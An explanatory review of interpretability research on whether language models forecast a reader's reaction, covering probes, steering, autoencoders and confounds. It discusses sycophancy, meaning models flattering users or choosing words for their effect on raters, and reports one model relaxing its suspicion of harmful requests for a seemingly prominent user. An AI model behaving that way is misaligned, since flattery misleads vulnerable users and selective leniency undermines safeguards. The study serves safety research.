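# Whether language models represent how a reader will react to their response

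## What is being looked for and how activations are read

A large language model is a program that produces text in small pieces, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that it computes from all the text so far. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT run on language models that developers have trained further to answer people. Their answers may convince, annoy or reassure a reader. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, can ask whether the numbers inside a model, while it writes a reply, represent a prediction of what the reader will believe, feel or approve of afterwards. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on related subjects, such as emotion, persuasion and grading.

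Suppose an excited user tells an assistant that they have just put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and asks for its opinion. The user believes the investment is a good one and probably hopes the assistant will agree. A candid reply would warn that the price could collapse and that retirement money seldom belongs in one volatile asset. It might leave the user worried, less sure of the decision, and perhaps irritated with the assistant. A flattering reply to the same user in the same initial mood would congratulate them on their foresight, and would probably leave them pleased, more confident, and inclined to rate the answer highly.

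Let *c* be the conversation so far and *s* the reader's current state, meaning what they believe, feel and want before the response arrives. Let *r* be the response, *s′* the reader's state after reading it, and *u′* the reader's next message. Roughly, *s′* is a function of *s* and *r*. The model has no direct access to *s* or *s′*, only to *c*, which contains clues about *s*, and to whatever part of *r* it has already written. Even *u′* doesn't reliably reveal *s′*, because the user who got the warning may write back a polite thank-you while fuming, or may close the window and write nothing. The reader can also be someone other than the user. In a persuasion experiment, it is the person the model is trying to persuade. In training, it is often a human or automated grader, and the relevant part of *s′* is then the grader's judgement of the response.

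An anticipated-effect representation is activity inside the model that tracks *s′* and changes with *r* even when *s* stays the same. The second condition rules out a reading of the user's current mood, because a signal for "this user is excited" should not differ between the candid reply and the flattering one. The first condition is harder to establish. Activity that encoded only "this reply contains a warning" would change with *r* and, because warnings tend to worry people, would correlate with *s′*. A true forecast would also change when the same warning went to a different reader, such as one who already had second thoughts and would be relieved to hear them confirmed.

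The question matters because a system that merely continues text can produce the same sentence as one that picks words for their effect on a reader. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) contrasted a purely predictive model of text with one that acts on explicit beliefs to accomplish explicit goals, and argued that language models can, in some contexts, simulate goal-directed behaviour. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can forecast the consequences of its own outputs and still be only a predictor, and that it becomes an agent when it selects outputs in order to bring consequences about. By that standard, predicting that the cryptocurrency user will enjoy being flattered is harmless in itself, and might even help an assistant word the warning more gently. It becomes a problem if the assistant flatters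 the user because of that expected enjoyment. Bengio and colleagues treat sycophancy, the tendency of models to give people unwarranted agreement, as a present-day case of misalignment, and note that it can harm psychologically vulnerable users by validating dangerous beliefs or plans. A transcript of the flattering reply would not show which process produced it, so researchers look inside the model.

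### From a chat message to a vector

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token, partly by using the vectors at earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are called activations. The representation that runs from layer to layer is usually called the residual stream, the term *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses. Here *h* stands for the activation at one layer and one token. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so a message of a hundred tokens produces nearly 15 million numbers.

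In a chat, the model continues a conversation rather than a single string of text. Each message in the conversation has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", as Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs* explains. Software puts the messages into a fixed format, often with special markers at the start and end of each turn. After the user's message, the software can add a marker that opens the assistant's turn, though some models use no special marker there, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

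Researchers often read activations at the last token before the response, where the model has processed the whole of *c* and is about to produce the first token of *r*. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation there as the model's state before generation begins, and contrasts it with an average over the response tokens, which captures a concept as the model expresses it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) takes many of its measurements at the colon after the word "Assistant", just before the reply.

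Results can depend heavily on which token the activations are read from. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied how a small Qwen model chooses between sooner and later rewards. The activations for the two preferences overlapped heavily at the marker that closes the user's turn, but were cleanly separated three tokens later, at the word "assistant". The researchers could also decode an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from the same few tokens with about 95% accuracy. Since these tokens carry a lot of information, finding a particular piece of information there is weak evidence that it influences the reply.

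The activation at the last token before the response depends on *c* alone, because later tokens cannot influence earlier ones. If the same cryptocurrency message draws a candid reply on one run and a flattering reply on the next, the activation at that token is the same both times. Any forecast of *s′* at that token must therefore concern the replies the model is likely to write. To test whether a forecast changes with *r*, researchers can either alter *c* in a way that changes the reply but keeps the user the same, for instance by adding a developer's instruction to be encouraging, or read the activations inside the response.

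### Probes, steering and autoencoders

The simplest instrument is the linear probe. Researchers run many conversations through the model, record *h* for each, attach a label (say, 1 if the user is excited and 0 if not) and fit a small classifier:

*ŷ* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, *b* is a single number, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses this form to test whether activations distinguish correct from incorrect answers in multiple-choice questions. The weights *w* define a direction, and the score rises as the activation moves further in that direction. Researchers keep the model's own weights fixed and measure the probe's accuracy only on examples they did not use to fit it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) follows this procedure at the last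 prompt token, with nine labels instead of two. Probes can also predict future outcomes, as in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which uses activations from before generation to predict whether the model's answer will succeed. A good score shows that the activations contain the information in an easily extracted form. Probes still need controls, because the model may not use that information and a classifier that saw only the visible text might have done as well. Labels for *s′* are also hard to get, since somebody has to find out what readers believed or felt after reading.

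Steering tests whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing those activations. While the model runs, researchers replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*d*, where *d* is a direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. They often compute *d* by taking the average activation over examples that show some property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. In an illustration from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a model's output ordinarily disclaims any personal preferences, but when researchers switch on its "pirate" features, the output gives plundering for treasure as the model's favourite activity.

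Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, combined a probe with steering in Llama, a Meta model with public weights. The probe distinguished between ways of responding before the model had generated a word, with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.87. Adding the corresponding direction raised the behaviour from 0% to 86% of responses, and removing it cut the behaviour's natural rate by more than half. Removing a random direction of equal length changed nothing. This comparison matters because any sufficiently rough interference with a network's activations may alter what it writes. The results are about as strong as evidence of this kind gets, but they concern how the model responds, not what a reader makes of the response.

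A failed steering attempt is harder to interpret. Robertson and colleagues found that some concepts can be steered at a wide range of layers and strengths, while others need narrow tuning, so a fixed setting can make a usable direction look useless. In the experiments of Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the probe was most accurate at layer 26 (99.2%). Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, and steering only at layer 26 would have missed most of the effect.

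Probes and most steering vectors require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), the encoder computes *f* = ReLU(*Mh* + *b*), where *M* is a learned matrix and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. A decoder then adds up the active features' directions, each weighted by its entry in *f*, to approximate *h*. Training balances the accuracy of that approximation against the number of active features. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 64,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once. People or other language models then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate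 it most. When a Qwen model included Chinese in an answer to an English prompt, the team ranked the active features, found a strong one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, which stopped the mixing. The names are still interpretations. A feature labelled "pleased user" might respond to praise in the text, to the user being pleased now, or to the prospect of the user being pleased later. An ordinary sparse autoencoder also works on one token at a time, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even short transcripts can yield thousands to millions of feature activations. Researchers there tried averaging the activations over a whole turn first, which gave fewer features, and these described the turn more broadly.

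The newest of these methods, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the dictionary with sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two additional copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes an activation *h* and writes a short text *z*. The other, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and produces a vector AR(*z*). Training minimises the average squared distance ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for texts that allow a closer reconstruction. This objective does not require *z* to be readable English or to be true. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries of the text that led up to each activation, and by penalising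 drift during later training. The finished NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, where 0% means always guessing the average activation.

An NLA needs no labels for the property of interest, and its descriptions can mention things nobody thought to probe for. It also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens of text for every activation, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The descriptions contain errors, sometimes including details that appear nowhere in the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore pair them with interventions. They edit a description, run both versions through the reconstructor, and steer with the difference between the two vectors. If an NLA described an activation in the cryptocurrency chat as "the user will be delighted", one could change "delighted" to "upset", steer with the resulting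 difference, and see whether the advice changed.

### Three stages of training

Developers train chat models in stages, and each stage gives a different reason to expect a model to forecast its reader's reaction. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of mostly human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues observe that representing people's emotional states probably helps with this task, since a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one. The same reasoning extends to reactions. In a novel or a forum thread, what someone says after a warning differs from what they say after a compliment, so estimating how a remark will be received can help the model predict the text that follows.

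Developers then fine-tune the model on example dialogues, training it to produce the assistant's side. They often leave the user's words out of the training objective, a practice called loss masking, so this stage does not reward the model for predicting what users say.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and receives a score for each. The score may come from human raters, from a reward model (a second network trained to imitate such raters) or from an automated grader such as software tests. Training then makes high-scoring responses more probable. Bengio and colleagues point out that when people's preferences set the score, this explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators. In the notation above, the reward depends on the evaluator's *s′*. If raters prefer the flattering answer about the cryptocurrency, training will make flattery more likely,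 whether the model predicts that the rater will be pleased or has only learned a habit of congratulating people, because both earn the same score.

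## What models encode about the reader before they answer

Predicting how a reader will take a reply requires some estimate of the reader. Researchers have found many such estimates in the activations of language models before the reply begins. They concern *s*, the current reader state, or lasting traits of the reader, and some of them influence what the model writes. They also create the most basic difficulty in the search for *s′*. People's current mood often predicts their mood a minute later, so a probe can predict the later mood from the model's estimate of the current one alone.

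### Traits of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for representations of four user traits in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real chats are seldom labeled with these traits, so the researchers had language models play users with each trait. They added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" after the last user message, then trained a linear probe to predict the trait from the activation at its final token. At the best layer, accuracy on held-out conversations ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

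The appended sentence is a weakness because it may lead the model to infer a trait that it would have ignored when answering. Chen and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the user's message, without the appended sentence. These were slightly less accurate (91% to 96%) but better for steering. For each trait, the researchers took 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, steered the model towards opposite values, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its value. GPT-4 succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After being steered towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

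Current models also treat users differently depending on who they seem to be. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *user awareness in frontier models* that systems including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a particular well-known AI researcher.

When Chen and colleagues tried their probes on 19 real people, the readings matched the participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns. A mismatch could mean that the probe misread the model or that the model misjudged the person. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these errors. They inferred a Llama model's estimate of a user's gender from its behaviour, for instance by having it write an imaginary Wikipedia biography of the user. They then trained a second model to answer questions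 about the Llama model's activations. On real conversations, the second model's answers matched the user's true gender 61% of the time and the Llama model's estimate 73% of the time.

A model can strongly represent an estimate of the reader that is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. Their NLA descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the reply, based on spurious cues. The researchers traced the behavior to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. A forecast of *s′* based on such an estimate would be wrong too, so a study that scores probes only against what readers actually felt could miss that forecast.

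Probes trained on artificial conversations can also perform poorly on natural ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. On similar prompts, the probes for a Llama model scored 0.99 on macro-F1, which weights every category equally and equals 1 for perfect classification. The same probes scored 0.43 on natural chats, while probes trained on natural chats scored 0.70. The 13 attributes tested included the user's emotional state (neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad or excited) and whether the user was looking for the truth or for confirmation. The labels came from the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so the 0.70 measures agreement with the model's estimate, not whether that estimate was correct.

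Holmov and colleagues also changed these estimates by steering through a learned, compressed version of the activation, 128 numbers long. On the Llama model, this flipped the answer about the chosen attribute in 78% of trials, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random direction. However, the other attributes also flipped in 37% of trials on average.

The model's estimates of the user also update during a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested this with conversations, generated by Google's Gemini 2.5, in which a user of one age group was replaced by a user of another after two messages. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B detected the new age group almost immediately when the user announced the change. When the change was unannounced, the probe took an average of zero to two further turns, depending on the new user's age. However, when asked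 directly for the user's age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". Because the estimates update so quickly, a signal that shifts over a conversation may be tracking changes in the reader after they happen rather than forecasting them.

### What the user wants from the reply

What someone hoped to hear often indicates how they will take an answer, which their age rarely does. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages from people who share something they have made and want it either recognised or evaluated. The two versions of each message ended identically, for example with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." They differed only in the sentence before, which either expressed pride or asked for blunt criticism. Kwon combined 60 objects with eight wordings of each intent, trained a probe to tell the two intents apart using seven pairs of wordings,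 and tested it on the eighth.

The probe identified the intent every time at the best layer of Qwen2.5-3B, just before the reply. A classifier that only counted the words of the message scored 48%, about chance. Five other models gave the same result. Kwon then removed any statement of the preference, so the sender mentioned only context, such as that the object was a present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. The probe still scored 87% to 95%, against 65% for word counting. Word counting is a weak text-only baseline, though. A capable language model could probably also infer the intent from the message, so the probe's advantage shows that the activations hold an inference from the text, which an outside reader might also make.

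The models did not always act on that inference. When the sender wanted recognition, Qwen2.5-3B refrained from unsolicited feedback only 65% of the time. Steering along the intent direction raised this to 98%, but the effect depended on the layer. Steering at layer 24, where the probe was already perfect, left the rate at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Three of the six models had this problem, and the other three mostly gave recognition without steering. A model can therefore encode what would please the user and still write something else, and the same could be true of a forecast of the reader's reaction.

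In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what a user might want, a method they call Verbalized Assumptions. On questions about personal conflicts and dilemmas, the most frequent two-word phrase in the descriptions was "seeking validation", an assumption that bears directly on flattery. The researchers also had models score nine assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user seeks validation, that the user seeks emotional support, and that the user is right.

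They then trained 63 linear probes to predict these scores from a Llama model's activations, averaged over the prompt. The probes explained an average of 64% of the variance in the 70-billion-parameter model and 50% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the scores came from other models, such as GPT-4o or Gemini. Probes trained on those scores show that Llama's activations contain what another model would infer from the same words, but not that Llama itself makes the assumption.

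Steering gave stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues added each probe's direction to the model's activations at strengths from −4 to 4 and had a language model rate the replies for social sycophancy, meaning excessive emotional validation, evasive advice, or acceptance of a doubtful premise. Strengthening assumptions such as validation-seeking made replies more validating, and weakening them made replies less so. For all but three of these probes, the rank correlation between strength and validation was above 0.89. The method reduced sycophancy about as much as steering against sycophancy directly, but it lowered a reward model's score for the replies by about 10% at worst, compared with more than 50% for the direct method.

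Effects on factual sycophancy were small and noisy, and steering towards "this user wants objectivity" made replies more evasive, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Cheng and colleagues also caution that their directions may capture correlated features of language, or that an unidentified factor may cause both the assumption and the behaviour.

The assumption may also be inaccurate. When a question's wording hinted at a wish for reassurance, people expected emotional or esteem support in 94% of cases if the question went to another person, and in 58% if it went to an AI. The first group judged what the asker was seeking, while the second said what support they themselves would expect from an AI, and this slight difference in task may account for part of the gap. If the rest is real, a model that learned from conversations between people could overestimate how much its users want comfort.

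### How a reading of the present passes for a forecast

Suppose a researcher labels conversations by whether the user ended up pleased, and a probe at the last token before the response predicts the label well. The probe may have found a forecast, or it may have found the user's mood. A distinction from the design of dialogue systems helps here. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) separates the user's state from a model of how the system's actions change that state, and from a model of how the state shows up in what the user says. In the notation used here, the last two are *p*(*s′* | *s*, *r*) and *p*(*u′* | *s′*). A probe that has access only to *s* can still exploit the average over replies:

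*p*(*s′* | *s*) = Σ*ᵣ* *p*(*s′* | *s*, *r*) *p*(*r* | *s*)

If the average mood after a reply differs between users who were pleased beforehand and users who weren't, then mood before the reply predicts mood after it. For example, 600 of 1,000 users might be pleased before the reply, with 90% of them and 30% of the others pleased afterwards.

| | Pleased afterwards | Not pleased afterwards | Total |
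|---|---|---|---|
| Pleased before | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Not pleased before | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

A probe that detects only the user's present mood, and predicts that it will last, is right for 540 + 280 = 820 users, or 82%. Always guessing "pleased" is right for 66%. The probe is 16 percentage points more accurate than that guess, without any information about the reply.

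The numbers in the preceding example are invented, and real moods do not always last. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (Bian, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90,000 Chinese customer-service dialogues built from transcribed calls. Annotators compared the emotion in each user utterance with the emotion in the user's first meaningful one. By their counts, 93% of the comparisons that started neutral were still neutral. Of those that started negative, only 6% were still negative, and 91% had become neutral. Predicting that the emotion would be the same as at the start would be right 80% of the time, compared with 93% for always predicting neutral. These comparisons can span a whole call, and moods may well be more stable from one message to the next. A probing study therefore has to measure how well the current state alone predicts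 the outcome in its own data.

Researchers can fix this by keeping the user the same and varying the reply. In the cryptocurrency case, the same excited user would get the candid warning in one version and the flattering congratulations in the other. The researcher selects users who would be pleased by only one of the two replies, then uses the probe to classify each reply as pleasing or not. Since *s* is the same in both versions, a probe that uses only *s* gives both the same score. It labels one reply correctly and the other wrongly for every user, and its accuracy falls from 82% to 50%.

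The test must include only users who are pleased by one reply but not the other, because the mood probe would regain its advantage on users who are pleased by both or neither. The activations must also come from within or after the reply, or from prompts with different instructions.

### Hard cases for the definition

An assumption about what the user wants to hear belongs to *s*, because it is equally true whether the model is writing the warning or the congratulations. It resembles a forecast because "this user wants to hear that the investment was wise" practically implies that praise will please them. But an anticipated-effect representation would have to combine the assumption with the reply, indicating satisfaction for the congratulations and disappointment for the warning. The steering results of Cheng and colleagues do not show that models do this. A model could follow a learned rule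 that goes straight from "seeks validation" to validating, without estimating how the user will feel.

Irritability is a stable trait that predicts annoyance after almost any reply. A probe that detects only irritability would therefore predict annoyance well across users, but it couldn't predict which replies would annoy a given user more. The trait still matters to a forecast, because a blunt warning may greatly annoy an irritable person and hardly bother a placid one. If *f*(*s*, *r*) is the annoyance that the activations indicate for user *s* and reply *r*, a real forecast should make the difference *f*(*s*, blunt) − *f*(*s*, gentle) larger for irritable users. That difference would be zero for everyone if the activations encoded only the trait, and the same for everyone if the activations encoded only the reply's bluntness.

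Some moods will stay the same whatever the model replies. A user whose father died last week asks for help with a spreadsheet formula, and will be sad whether the answer is curt or kind. Because the user is also sad now, a probe that detects sadness in the model can't show whether the model is predicting the user's reaction or only representing their current mood. The conversation is still useful as a control. If the supposed forecast of sadness drops when the reply is kind, even though the user's sadness does not, the probe is probably picking up the tone of the reply.

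## What prediction of the response and the next message already explains

Giving the same user two different replies shows whether a probe detects only the user's mood, but not whether it detects only the reply. Language models carry some information about text they have not yet written, and an upcoming congratulation usually means a pleased reader, so a probe could predict the reader's reaction from information about the reply alone. Models also learn from dialogues in which people answer one another, so their activations may help predict the reader's next message, *u′*, without encoding the belief or feeling behind it, *s′*. A model could have both abilities without predicting what the reader will believe or feel.

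### Plans for unwritten text

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that probes can predict several properties of a chat model's whole answer before it writes the first word. The researchers recorded the activations of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at the end of a prompt, then had each model write its answer by always choosing the most likely token. Small neural networks, slightly more flexible than linear probes, predicted how long the answer would be, how many steps a maths solution would take, which animal would appear in a story, which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, and whether an answer would be correct. Probes trained on one set of prompts also beat chance on another. The models' own estimates were much worse. When asked in advance how long an answer would be, models without chat training gave estimates that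 had almost no correlation with the real length, and most chat models did only slightly better.

This information isn't necessarily a plan. If the model always picks the most likely token, the prompt determines the answer and all its properties. For example, a request for a detailed essay gets a long answer, so a probe could predict the length from a representation of the request. Dong and colleagues compared their classifiers with random guessing, but a classifier that saw only the prompt might also have beaten random guessing. They leave open whether the activations influence the answer.

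Rhyming couplets allow a stricter test, because the last word of the second line has to fit a sound set by the first. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model wrote the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was already active at the start of that line. The line ended in "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed this feature, and in "habit" when they suppressed only "rabbit".

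Other models rhyme without relying on such a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyming word from the activation at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appears. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, the probes did clearly better at the line break than one token later. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect at any layer, but replacing the activation at the last word of the first line did switch the rhyme.

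*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how a model can do this. The larger models in that study start the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, features that mark the approaching line break activate and direct attention back to the rhyme sound. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the line break could set the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, although the two models are similar in size.

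Poetry is also a special case. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui found that probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided probes altogether, because a probe's score depends partly on what the probe itself can learn. They compressed a small model's activations into discrete codes and measured the mutual information between the code *A* for the prompt and the code *B* for a later token:

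*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

The sum is over all pairs of codes, and the result is zero if knowing one code reveals nothing about the other. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In models trained to find a path through a network of points, the shared information stayed high and was sometimes greater for a later step than for an earlier one, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. The activations also carried more information about a correct path that the model didn't take than about a wrong one.

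Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the horizon depends on the task, and they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their grammar and path puzzle tasks don't resemble advice to a worried investor, so the result doesn't show how far ahead a chat model prepares. The broad properties that Dong and colleagues studied matter more here than exact words, because a reader's reaction depends on whether the answer agrees with them, how blunt it is and how long it is. A model may settle some of these properties early.

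### How a plan passes for a forecast

In the test from the previous section, every user receives both the candid warning and the flattering congratulations, and exactly one of them pleases the user. Suppose the congratulations please 80 of 100 users and the warning pleases the other 20. A probe that detects only whether a reply is congratulatory, and labels only congratulations as pleasing, gets both replies right for 80 users and both wrong for 20. Its accuracy is 80%, although it has no information about any individual user.

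The accuracy depends entirely on the mix of users. With 50 users of each kind, the same probe would score 50%, while a probe that had detected a real forecast would still be right for both groups. It is therefore hard to distinguish a forecast of pleasure from a plan to praise in a study where most participants like praise.

Planned properties of the response are already available in the activations before it starts, so reading them there doesn't solve the problem. For example, emotion readings at the colon after "Assistant" may reflect the tone of the coming reply. Activations inside the response also reflect the words the model has already written, so the text-only baseline needs to include those words too. Steering can mislead in the same way. If adding a supposed "pleased reader" direction makes the cryptocurrency advice more flattering, the direction may encode flattering text rather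 than the reader's reaction.

### How the reader's reply can shape earlier activations

Next-turn prediction is harder to separate from a forecast, because predicting what someone will write often involves estimating how they feel. During pretraining, the loss at position *j* of a dialogue, written ℓ*ⱼ*, is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Because that probability depends partly on the activations at earlier tokens, training also works out how the computation at each earlier position *i* contributed to the loss at *j*, and adjusts the weights so that the earlier activations would have helped more. If θ*ᵢ* stands for the weights as the model applies them at position *i* (they are the same weights everywhere), the total gradient is

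∇*L* = Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* ∂ℓ*ⱼ*/∂θ*ᵢ*, for all *j* ≥ *i*

The terms with *j* = *i* improve the prediction at the current token, while those with *j* > *i* reward computation at that token that helps with later predictions.

Suppose a forum thread contains a blunt warning about cryptocurrency, followed by the reply "I didn't ask for a lecture." In training, the loss on "lecture" sends a signal back to the model's activations on the warning. The reply would be easier to predict if those activations encoded that the recipient would take offence. So ordinary pretraining can, in principle, teach a model to anticipate a reader's reaction while it is still processing the message that causes it.

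Whether models do prepare in this way is a separate question. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons why an activation might be useful later. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later token, even though it doesn't help with the next one. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps with the next token happens to help later as well. If the activations in the warning encode a harsh tone, that encoding is a breadcrumb, because it helps the model both continue in that tone and predict an offended reply. An estimate that the reader will take offence would be pre-caching if it didn't help predict the rest of the warning.

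To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by deleting the terms with *j* > *i*. Such a model can still use earlier activations, but training doesn't reward it for preparing them. On an artificial task that required storing intermediate results, ordinary models did well, while myopic ones did little better than always answering zero. The difference was small on natural language. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 when it had no access to earlier activations. Most of the benefit of context therefore came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters the researchers tested, a small size by current standards. The training sequences were also only 64 tokens long, shorter than many replies from a chat assistant.

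Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) added a third route, circuit sharing, in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. Because a model applies the same weights at every position, a feature it learns for one position can also appear at others where it has no use. A feature for an annoyed speaker, learned from the words of annoyed speakers, might therefore become active in the message that annoyed them. In very small models trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found that myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than Wu and colleagues had found. But in the larger Gemma 2 2B, the features most useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead tended to be those that mainly affected the next token. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

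A model can predict replies very well without forecasting them while it writes the warning. It can start predicting the reader's words when the reader's turn begins. Starting earlier helps because the model can do only limited computation at each token. If a study found a pre-cached forecast inside the warning, training would have put it there to predict the reader's words, and the forecast might not affect how the warning is worded.

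### What loss masking removes

When developers fine-tune a chat model with loss masking, they multiply ℓ*ⱼ* by zero wherever the token to be predicted is the user's, though the model still processes the user's words. In terms of the routes that Rofin and colleagues distinguish, masking removes the direct reward for predicting the user's words, the reward for preparing for them during the preceding answer, and any features that learning to predict those words would have spread through shared weights.

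Masked fine-tuning still includes the loss on later assistant turns. If a user writes "I didn't ask for a lecture" and the assistant apologises, the loss on the apology also trains how the model processes the original warning. But the complaint is already in the context by then, so having predicted it earlier helps little. If the example ends with the assistant's first answer, there is no later loss. Masked fine-tuning therefore does little to train the model to predict the reader's reaction. It doesn't erase what the model learned in pretraining, where the loss would have covered the whole forum thread, including the replies. Some newer methods do train models on user replies, including predicted ones, and these again reward predicting the user's reaction.

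### Having a model write the user's turn

We can check what remains after all this training by letting a chat model continue the conversation as the user. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) tested 11 open models this way: eight from the Qwen3.5 family, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7 from Z.ai. After each model answered a question, the researchers added the marker that opens a user's turn and let the model continue. Another language model judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacted to something specific in the conversation. On a sample that people also labelled, the judge agreed with them 90.5% of the time.

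The questions came from five benchmarks of school maths, expert-level science and instruction following. Genuine follow-ups were rare at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most likely token. Five of the eight Qwen models produced none on the maths problems. Some rates were higher but still modest, such as 13.1% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder set of science questions and 9.7% for the largest Qwen model on an instruction-following benchmark.

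The failures differed between model families. The Qwen models repeated the original prompt in 78.5% of cases, often word for word. The gpt-oss models mostly repeated or paraphrased the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often wrote planning notes in the assistant's voice. Most of these outputs don't depict a user's reaction, so they are not bad guesses about one.

Raising the temperature to 1, so that the model samples from the probabilities it computes, produced many more genuine follow-ups. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model went from none to 22.0% on the maths problems and from 1.5% to 35.9% on the harder science questions. Some models barely changed, and the larger gpt-oss model stayed at 0.1% on maths. In the Qwen family, accuracy rose with size while the follow-up rate had no consistent relation to it:

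| Qwen3.5 model (billions of parameters) | Maths accuracy | Follow-ups on maths, temperature 0 | Follow-ups on maths, temperature 1 | Follow-ups on instruction following, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 21.7% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| 27 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 30.7% |
| 35 | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% | 13.3% |
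| 122 | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 25.3% |
| 397 | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

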